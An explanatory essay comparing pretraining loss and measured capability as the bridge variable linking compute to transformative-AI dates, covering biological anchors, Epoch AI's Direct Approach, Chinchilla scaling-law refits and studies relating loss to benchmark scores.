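# Pretraining loss or measured capability: which should link compute to impact in AI timeline forecasts?

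## What is a bridge variable, and why does a timeline forecast need one?

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach some milestone, usually as a probability for each future year. A common milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. Funders use such estimates to plan. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) interviewed Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She explained that if there were a plausible case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years, Open Philanthropy would direct more money towards AI risk and could bet on particular institutions and techniques.

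The definition describes an effect on the world without specifying what kind of software would produce it. Cotra made it more concrete by requiring economic growth to speed up tenfold, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Others use different thresholds. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists four definitions, one of which requires AI to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work. The paper also acknowledges that the meaning of "comparable to the industrial revolution" is far from obvious.

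Nobody has a data series of past AI-driven industrial revolutions to extend. Forecasters do have series for computing power, spending and test scores, so they build a chain with four links:

1. An input that they can project from its past, such as computing power or simply the date.
2. A bridge variable, which is the quantity that takes them from the input to a claim about AI's effects.
3. A threshold, the value of the bridge variable at which they declare the milestone reached.
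4. The effect on the world that they expect to follow.

An interactive model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has all four. It multiplies projected spending on the largest training run by the computation a dollar will buy, then by expected improvements in algorithms. If the product for a given year exceeds a required amount, the model counts transformative AI as achieved. Epoch AI runs the model many times with different plausible values, and the forecast probability for a given year is the share of runs that exceed the required amount by then. The required amount comes from the Direct Approach, which derives it from how well language models predict text.

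The fourth link in that model is an assumption, because no step checks whether the economy would speed up once the computation is available. Most timeline models share this feature to some degree. This is why the choice of bridge variable matters so much, since even a careful projection is of little use if the variable has little to do with real work.

### Compute, loss and capability

Training is the process by which an AI model adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, over a very large set of examples. Training compute is the amount of computation this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication). GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a thousand times as much)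 in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Raw FLOP understate progress because researchers also find ways to get more out of each operation. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much computation an older algorithm would have needed for the same result. If a new method needs 10^25 FLOP to match what used to take 10^26, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26 effective FLOP. Astral Codex Ten gives recent Epoch AI estimates that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together make effective compute grow about 10.7-fold. The algorithmic figure is much less certain, because estimates vary by a factor of ten depending on whether researchers measure it on an easy task or a hard one.

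For a language model, most training has traditionally been pretraining, in which the model reads enormous amounts of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). At every position it assigns a probability to each possible token. The error at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

error = −ln(p)

Suppose the next word is "bridge". A model that gave "bridge" a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.69. A model that gave it 0.9 has an error of 0.11, and one that gave it 0.01 has an error of 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large errors. Pretraining loss, technically called cross-entropy, is the average of this error over many tokens, and lower is better. This average can be converted back into a probability. For example, a model with errors of 0.69 on one word and 0.11 on another has a loss of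 0.40, the same as if it had given each correct word a probability of about 67%.

After pretraining, developers refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions. They can also let the finished model use more computation on each answer. Neither step has much to do with predicting ordinary text.

Measured capability is a model's performance on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Many recent benchmarks test AI agents, which combine a model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task over many steps. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built a simple scaffold that gave each model two command shells and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages. They tested it on SWE-Bench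 Verified, a set of software engineering problems, and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

### Biological anchors: a threshold borrowed from the brain

The best-known timeline model of the early 2020s had no measured link between compute and ability. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used training compute itself as the bridge variable and took the threshold from biology. Her starting point was an estimate by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so she guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times that to run. To get from the cost of running such a model to the cost of training it, she used a formula:

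training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the computation the model performs per second of human-equivalent experience, and P is its number of parameters, which she put at around 3 × 10^14. The term K·P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, with K and α estimated from machine learning theory and experiment. H is the length of one example, meaning how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. (Cotra's name for H is "effective horizon length". It is not the time horizon of later forecasts, which is a measurement of finished AI agents.)

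H could be a second or several years, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on its value, the median requirement ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. She put 65% of her probability on three versions of this calculation, with short, medium and long examples. Another 5% went to the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, 10% to a variant based on the size of the human genome, and 10% to all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolutionary history. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the median for evolution as about 10^41 FLOP. The last 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. Cotra then projected when someone could afford the computation. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the result as a roughly 15% probability by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

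Filan asked Cotra why her forecast went through biology, suggesting that it might be more natural to plot what AI could do over the decades and extend the line. Cotra replied that people could not agree on what to put on the vertical axis. She had heard that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs and so had a thousand years to go, but also that it had solved vision, hearing, motor control and language and needed only a couple of years of work to combine them. The brain comparison gave her something a little more measurable, though her model's estimate of the required compute still spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

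According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecast now looks about twenty years too late, mostly because it underestimated the growth of effective compute. Cotra projected growth of about 3.6-fold a year, against a later estimate of 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she assumed. A forecast can therefore go badly wrong on its inputs whatever bridge variable it uses.

### What to extrapolate, and against what

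Forecasters today have better candidates for the vertical axis than Cotra did in 2020, including pretraining loss and the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. Debates over which to use often conflate the choice of what to extrapolate (loss or measured capability) with the choice of what to extrapolate it against (compute or calendar time).

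Forecasters usually pair loss with compute and capability with time, but they can also plot benchmark scores against compute, or turn a loss forecast into dates by projecting how compute will grow. Every compute-based forecast needs such a projection to arrive at a calendar year.

The choice between release date and training compute as the horizontal axis affects the forecast. Release date predicts capability only because compute and algorithms have both improved steadily over time, so a trend fitted to dates will keep rising even if spending on compute stalls. A compute-based forecast can account for that slowdown, as Epoch AI did by capping training costs at a share of world output. However, release dates are public, while developers no longer disclose the training compute of most leading models, which is why Pimpale and colleagues used dates instead for their own predictions.

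Their backtest is useful because it varies the two choices separately. They fitted each method on older models, used it to predict newer models' scores on six benchmarks, and compared the predictions with the actual scores. Some methods predicted the scores directly from the input. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer, or PC-1, a single number that captures most of the variation across many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for leading models, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

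| Intermediate measure | Predicted from training compute | Predicted from release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Elo looks like the worst bridge variable in one column and a good one in the other. Someone who compared only Elo predicted from date with PC-1 predicted from compute would conclude that Elo was the better measure, but the difference came from the input. Anyone who compares a forecast based on loss and compute with one based on capability and date makes the same mistake if they credit the bridge variable for the better result. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the data set had only 38 models, few of them at the frontier, and the errors are noisy.

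The table does not name pretraining loss, but it includes a close proxy, adjusted compute. Pimpale and colleagues adjusted each model's compute to the smallest amount that would reach the same loss according to a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives loss from model size and amount of training data. Ordering models by adjusted compute is therefore the same as ordering them by predicted loss. This does not test measured loss, because the formula does not account for improvements in data and algorithms that differ between developers.

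### Four tests for a bridge variable

A good bridge variable has to be precise, predictable, stable when training methods change, and interpretable. Loss and measured capability have different weaknesses on these four tests.

Precision is how much a number reflects the model rather than the measurement. Loss averages over so many tokens that chance hardly affects it, at least on a fixed body of text. Agent scores depend heavily on the scaffold. With the simple scaffold of Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Benchmarks can also run out of hard tasks. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set.

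A bridge variable is predictable if it can be forecast from the inputs. Loss falls smoothly as models and data grow, which is why scaling laws exist. General measures of capability have also followed regular trends. Pimpale and colleagues found that linear fits against compute or release date explained more than 91% of the variation in both Elo and PC-1 among leading models. The backtest errors deserve more attention than the fit, because successfully predicting later points is stronger evidence than closely fitting past ones.

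Stability has become harder to assume. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in barnoldlaw's *AI Safety* (2026), finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Pretraining loss is fixed before those techniques begin, so it cannot reflect their gains. Capability scores do reflect them, but the old trend may then stop holding. Astral Codex Ten points to a bend in the time horizon trend around 2024, when models began to use much more computation while answering. Elo has a further problem because a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, which keeps changing.

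A bridge variable is interpretable if someone can say which of its values matter. Pimpale and colleagues chose their measures of ability based on whether they were easy to compute, available for many models and predictive of benchmark scores. Those are sensible criteria for forecasting benchmarks, but a timeline forecast also needs a threshold that can be related to real-world work. Nobody could name a job that corresponds to a fall in loss from 1.9 to 1.8. An eight-hour time horizon is easier to relate to a working day, but METR cautions that it would not mean AI could automate all jobs. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and need far less background knowledge than a professional brings to everyday work.

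## How does a forecast get from training compute to transformative AI through loss?

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to find the level of pretraining loss at which AI would become transformative. Their method, the Direct Approach, supplies the compute requirement in Epoch AI's timeline model. The method converts loss into how much of a model's writing an expert would have to read before recognising that no human wrote it. If that is more than the length of a scientific paper, Barnett and Besiroglu take the model to be about as good at science as the people who write such papers.

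The Direct Approach was meant as an alternative to biological anchors, which gave no intermediate predictions to check. It still has large unknowns, but experiments could measure some of them.

### From compute to loss

The scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted one formula to the final losses:

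L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (The page for Epoch AI's interactive model prints A = 306, which looks like a misprint. Using 306 would cut the compute requirements below by a factor of about 2.3, which is small next to the other uncertainties.)

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor of human writing would have, because people do not always choose the same next word. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Together, the second and third terms are the reducible loss.

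Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, works out the lowest reducible loss a budget of C FLOP can buy if the developer makes that trade as well as possible:

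reducible loss = 1070 / C^0.154

The exponent equals αβ/(α + β). Because it is so small, halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times as much compute.

### From loss to evidence

A hypothetical judge reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a human or a model wrote it, starting with even odds. If human writers would use the next token with probability 0.03 and the model with probability 0.02, the token is 1.5 times as likely to have come from a human, so the odds move to 1.5 to 1 in favor of a human. Each further token multiplies the odds by its own ratio.

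Adding is easier than multiplying, so take logarithms. If p is the probability of the token in human writing and q the probability the model gives it, the token adds this much evidence for a human author:

ln(p/q) = (−ln q) − (−ln p)

The first part on the right is the model's prediction error on that token, which averages to the loss L over human text. The second part is the error a perfect predictor would make, which averages to the entropy of human text. If the fitted floor E equals that entropy, the average evidence per token is the reducible loss, L − E. Information theorists call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.25 means that each token of human text multiplies the odds in favour of a human author by about 1.28 on average.

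The derivation needs two approximations. First, when the model wrote the text, the evidence per token depends on how badly a human would predict the model, and Liu treats this as equal to L − E once the model and the human are close. Second, words in a text depend on one another, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics do not drift and that one long sample is representative of the rest. They acknowledge that real language does not quite behave like this.

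A judge who wants odds of 10 to 1 needs ln 10, or 2.30, units of evidence, which takes only about nine tokens at 0.25 units per token. Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of its samples a judge needs to tell it reliably from a human expert. In their example, a grandmaster judges a chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves. Most games end well before 250 moves, so the grandmaster could rarely identify the program from a single game.

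### The slowdown factor

Nine tokens is the figure for an ideal judge, who knows both probabilities for every token. A human reader knows neither. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this by dividing each update of the judge's log-odds by a constant, the slowdown factor s. The judge then needs s times as much text:

k = s × 2.30 / reducible loss

The result is the same if the judge updates perfectly but notices only 1/s of the evidence. With a slowdown of 53, a human judge would need about 500 tokens to tell Chinchilla's text from a human's.

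Epoch AI took the factor from an internal poll, with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. It calls the factor perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring it with an experiment in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure of its origin. Researchers would then compare how much the volunteers read with how much the ideal judge would need to read.

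Liu roughly estimated the slowdown from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. Players guessed correctly 60 to 70% of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies they gained 0.01 to 0.03 units of evidence per token. An ideal judge should gain about 0.14 units per token from a model trained with GPT-4's estimated compute, so the slowdown would be between 5 and 14. This is weak evidence because the game used several bots, most with unknown training compute, but it suggests a slowdown at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

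Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, doubted that a constant slowdown describes how human judges update on evidence, because a judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it and update faster. Sempere thought it more likely that people sometimes read a piece of evidence as pointing the wrong way.

### How much compute would a convincing paper take?

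Epoch AI's 80% interval for the threshold value of k runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000. It anchored this range to the length of a scientific paper, which it puts at 5,600 tokens (8.4 pages of 500 words, at 0.75 words per token).

Take k = 20,000 first, with a slowdown of 53 and odds of 10 to 1. The reducible loss has to fall to 53 × 2.30 / 20,000, which is 0.0061. Putting this into Liu's formula gives the compute:

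C = (1070 / 0.0061)^(1/0.154) ≈ 10^34 FLOP

For k = 5,600, the reducible loss only has to fall to 0.022, and the same calculation gives about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. A 3.6-fold change in the length of text changes the compute requirement about 4,000-fold, because solving the scaling law for compute turns its small exponent into a power of 6.5. Doubling k multiplies the compute by about 90.

Liu's 10-to-1 rule is slightly simpler than the one in Barnett and Besiroglu's report. Their judge stops at 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, which is 2.20 units of evidence. They also account for the judge sometimes stopping at the wrong answer. If 90% of the stops are right and 10% are wrong, the average net evidence at the stopping point is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76. Their judge decides sooner than Liu's, so a model must be closer to the floor to last the same number of tokens, which raises the compute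 requirement about sixfold.

The slowdown factor matters much more. The table applies the formula to both lengths and includes slowdowns near the 15th and 85th percentiles of Epoch AI's poll.

| Assumptions | FLOP for k = 5,600 | FLOP for k = 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of 10 to 1, slowdown 53 | 3 × 10^30 | 10^34 |
| 90% confidence with wrong stops, slowdown 53 | 2 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^34 |
| Odds of 10 to 1, slowdown 10 | 10^35 | 6 × 10^38 |
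| Odds of 10 to 1, slowdown 290 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^29 |

A lower slowdown means sharper judges, who make the test harder to pass, so the AI needs more compute. With a slowdown of 290, a paper-length imitation needs less compute than the largest training runs have already used. With Liu's estimate of around 10, it needs more than a billion times as much. The two rows differ only in the assumed skill of the people reading the AI's output.

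### From a compute requirement to a date

The ranges for k, the slowdown factor and the scaling-law parameters give a distribution of compute requirements. Epoch AI then lowers the probability of requirements that past training runs have already met or nearly met, because those runs did not produce transformative AI. Next, because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI multiplies each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths. A requirement of 10^34 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude above 10^25, becomes about 3 × 10^31.

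On the supply side, the model starts with a $61 million training run in 2023, the largest that year, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Spending grows by 146 to 246% a year until it approaches a cap between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output. Algorithmic progress is based on computer vision, where efficiency improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year. A multiplier adjusts this rate for potentially transformative models, and another parameter limits the total gain.

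In rough terms, 3 × 10^31 FLOP is about a million times 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's more recent estimates, closing that gap takes about six years from 2023. The full simulation has a median of 2029, a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. It gives a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100.

The median was 2036 when Epoch AI released the model in May 2023. The update log does not record the median after each revision, but it does show which changes could have brought the date forward:

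- On July 31, 2023 Epoch AI introduced the adjustment for the upper bound, which lowered the compute requirements. The same day it replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the computer vision estimate, which was slower and pushed the other way.
- On August 23 it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations. This would have moved the date slightly later.
- On October 20 it raised the growth rate of spending from 34–91% a year to the present range, and also raised algorithmic progress a little. It had previously followed the trend for the very largest training runs, and switched to the trend for all significant runs in its data.
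- On January 9, 2024 it stopped scaling the probabilities so that transformative AI was certain to arrive this century, which again pushed later.

The October revision was probably the most important. From 2023 to 2030, growth at the middle of the old range multiplies spending by about 30, and growth at the middle of the new range by about 2,000, before any cap. Nobody had learned anything new about loss or human judges. (The technical appendix on Epoch AI's page still lists the older growth rates, so anyone who rebuilds the model from the appendix will get later dates.)

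A comparison with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) shows the same dependence on inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on general forecasting questions) and 89 experts. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar and the institute put the participants' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into the model and changed nothing else.

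| | Epoch AI's inputs in 2023 | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in spending per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude per year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Participants' own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

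The ranges are not quite comparable, since Epoch AI's are 80% intervals and the tournament's are 90% intervals. Slower growth in spending delayed the median more than any other factor. Some forecasters thought training costs had levelled off at around $10 million.

Differences in inputs can't fully explain the gap between the last two rows. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gives 53% by 2070, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly. Part of the gap arises because the question required world output to exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year, while the model only requires enough compute to be available. Hadshar and the institute thought it very likely that the forecasters would reject the model's assumptions, and that seems right. The forecasters' main disagreement is with the steps from compute to economic effect.

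### Does convincing text amount to competent science?

Barnett and Besiroglu call their result a soft upper bound on the compute needed. It is an upper bound because copying people is harder than matching their results. For example, a program can beat every human at Go while playing in a way no human would. Developers may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than training a model to imitate it. AI could also transform the economy other than through science. The bound is soft because it holds only if the scaling law continues and the guesses for k and the slowdown are about right.

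Epoch AI thought the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, provided that models that generate text token by token remain dominant. The five-sevenths adjustment expresses this judgement as a number, but the fraction was not calculated from anything. Sempere summarises the method as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, but Epoch AI's dates look much more like a central forecast.

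The bound holds only if a model whose papers pass for human work can also do the research. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that any flaw in a model's competence would show up somewhere in its output, where a judge could use it to identify the model. This is persuasive for chess, where the moves are the whole task, but less so for science, because a paper reports events outside the text. A model could describe an experiment that never took place, with plausible numbers, and a reader who sees only the paper might be unable to tell. New discoveries raise a related problem, since an important paper differs from the papers before it. Sempere wondered whether the assumption that language is ergodic fails for exactly these papers.

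Barnett has conceded much of this. He was trying to predict when language models could reason reliably over long stretches of text, and he considered the further step to transformative AI a questionable assumption that he had not defended.

The slowdown factor weakens the argument further. Suppose a judge with a slowdown of 53 needs exactly one paper to tell a model's writing from a human's. The paper then contains 53 × 2.30, or 122, units of evidence on average, which would give an ideal judge odds of 10^53 to 1. So the model's writing still differs greatly from human writing, and the human judge misses most of the differences. Many of them may be harmless habits of style, but some could be mistakes in the science. The claim that indistinguishable work must be competent is strongest when the judge is ideal, but the compute estimate relies on a judge who is far from ideal.

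Average loss can also hide rare but serious errors. Sempere pointed out that a model might produce nearly perfect output with an occasional glaring error, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. The formula for k assumes that evidence builds up gradually, so that the judge stops close to the chosen level of confidence, but one glaring error can raise the judge's confidence far above that level. In a scientific paper, a single wrong sign in a derivation can ruin the result while adding almost nothing to the average loss over thousands of tokens.

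### How firm is the scaling law?

The Direct Approach depends on the scaling law holding far outside the range where anyone has tested it. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so a requirement of 10^34 FLOP is nearly 20 billion times larger.

Epoch AI researchers themselves found errors in the original fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the original paper made the fit even worse.

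The original formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20. The new fit implies about 20, which is consistent with their other two methods.

With the new values and the same slowdown of 53, the compute requirement for k = 20,000 falls from 10^34 to about 5 × 10^31 FLOP. For k = 5,600 it falls from 3 × 10^30 to about 4 × 10^28. The new floor is higher, but reducible loss falls faster as compute grows, which matters more over such a long extrapolation. When Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for AI, ran the new values through Epoch AI's code, transformative AI also arrived earlier. In its trials with the interactive model, changes to k and the slowdown factor that seemed reasonable to the group moved the median a few decades later.

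The floor, E, is a weak point. Hoffmann and colleagues thought it should correspond to the entropy of natural text, but it may only be the level at which one type of model, trained on one dataset, stops improving. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to a different collection of web text and got a floor of about 1.87. In the re-fit of the Chinchilla data, the standard error on E is 0.03, five times the reducible loss of 0.006 that k = 20,000 requires. If the true entropy were only 0.05 below the fitted floor, a judge with a slowdown of 53 would catch even an infinitely large model of this type after about 2,400 tokens, less than half a paper.

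Better fitting will not remove all of the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard method to fit the five-parameter law to four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. They then looked for other parameter values that fitted the same data at least as well, and extended all of the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Imperfect optimisation caused part of that spread, but on synthetic data two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed 75-fold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts held-out losses less well as the gap in compute between the fitted and held-out runs grows.

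These problems matter less for the law's original purpose, which was to help developers divide a compute budget between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that when α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute. A developer can therefore use the ratio without knowing the floor, whereas the Direct Approach depends on the very small gap between a model's loss and the floor.

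Liu drew a very different conclusion from nearly the same formula. Assuming a slowdown of 10 and fixed algorithms and hardware prices, Liu estimated that scaling up a GPT-style model until it could write a convincing paper would cost about 200 years of world output. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would need better data, a better architecture or some other addition, and would not be just a scaled-up GPT. Epoch AI's dates are much earlier in large part because its model includes continued progress in algorithms and hardware.

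When Barnett introduced the method, he thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, but he considered it a better foundation than the existing models and hoped that experiments would improve it. He and Besiroglu suggested measuring the slowdown factor and applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where researchers could compare the predicted compute with the compute it actually took to master each game.

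## How well does pretraining loss predict what a model can do?

The Direct Approach assumes that a model which predicts text well enough will also be competent, and Barnett and Besiroglu supported this assumption only by argument. Other researchers have tested the link by comparing many models' losses with their benchmark scores. There is fairly good evidence that models trained on the same text have about the same abilities when their losses are equal. But a timeline forecast also has to predict what models will be able to do at a loss nobody has reached yet, and the evidence that loss can predict this is much weaker.

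### The case for loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful prediction of loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss by fitting a curve to smaller models trained in the same way, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve had three fitted numbers, L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the loss floor. The prediction used no partial results from the run and was very accurate. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

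OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI extrapolated these success rates directly from compute, without using loss. The method also required every model to solve each problem at least once, given enough attempts, so it could not cover the tasks that matter most for a timeline, which are those that current models never solve.

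Some abilities surprised OpenAI anyway. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A year later, loss also seemed to explain ability better than model size did. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 English and Chinese datasets. When they plotted score against loss, the points from all three models fell on one curve, so a small model trained on more text did as well as a large model trained on less if both had the same loss. They found the same pattern in 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch, and in the published results for Meta's LLaMA models, except in the first tenth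 of the largest LLaMA model's training.

On eight of the datasets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The exceptions were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (maths word problems) and a Chinese counterpart of each. On these four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, but the threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart using the probability each model gave to the right answer.

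A forecaster who had seen only models with losses above 2.2 could have predicted the next model's loss perfectly and still had no sign that it would start solving maths problems.

Du and colleagues' own models all shared the same training text, tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and architecture. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public models from many organisations, treating each as a compression program. A model that gives higher probability to what comes next can store a text in fewer bits, and the number of bits is the model's total prediction error in different units. The study measured bits per character on recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks. For the general-purpose models, the correlation between average bits per character and average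 score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. The straight-line fit was typically off by 3.1 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues called this a universal principle, but their own checks suggest something narrower. The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the task, as when they compared maths scores with compression of ordinary web pages. They left three of Alibaba's Qwen models out of the maths fit because these had probably seen benchmark questions during training, and their scores were higher than their compression would suggest. The study also describes existing models and did not hold back the best ones to try to predict their scores.

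Later work has kept the core of the claim but added the condition that the models' pretraining data must be the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this version, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of stating loss). Under it, models with the same data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. A developer can use the correspondence to choose between two designs, since the one with the lower loss should be better, but a forecaster can't learn from it what either design will be able to do.

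### From compute to loss to score

To get from compute to a benchmark score, forecasters can work in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict loss from compute, then fit a curve that predicts the score from loss. A common choice for the curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that starts at the score a model would get by guessing and levels off near 100%:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^((L − m)/w))

Here L is the loss, g is the score from guessing, and m is the loss at which a model scores halfway between g and a perfect score. The parameter w sets how gradually the score rises.

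In an invented example, a test has four options per question, so g is 25%. Two small models, trained with 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, score 28% and 41%. Their losses are 2.314 and 2.128, calculated by adding the floor of 1.69 to the formula's lowest reducible loss for each budget. The sigmoid through these two points has m = 2.00 and w = 0.10. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP should have a loss of 1.905, so the method predicts a score of 79%.

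Suppose the smallest model had scored 26% or 30% instead of 28%, a difference that chance could easily produce on a test with a few hundred questions. The same calculation would then predict 93% or 68% for the large model, even though its predicted loss has not changed. Real forecasts use more than two models, but they have the same problem whenever most of their data come from the flat start of the curve.

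Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, made early use of the method. OpenAI had published benchmark results for eight sizes of GPT-3, all trained on 300 billion tokens. This was far more text than was efficient for the smaller models, so plotting accuracy against model size would have been misleading. Finnveden instead plotted accuracy against loss and used a scaling law to predict the loss of larger models. To compare 11 categories of task, Finnveden rescaled the scores so that random guessing was zero and a perfect score was one.

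Scores in most categories improved at similar rates and looked roughly linear against the logarithm of loss. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and a set of questions written to fool language models. Arithmetic and unscrambling scores stayed flat for the smaller models and then improved very quickly. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and sigmoids because it was unclear from the data where the curves would bend. The straight lines probably predicted scores above 90% too early, and the sigmoids were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

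Finnveden thought near-perfect scores would suggest that a model could automate many specific tasks, such as customer service and routine research assistance, but would provide little direct evidence about its ability to plan long-term or come up with new scientific ideas. Later posts in the series added newer models to the graphs, up to PaLM-2 and GPT-4.

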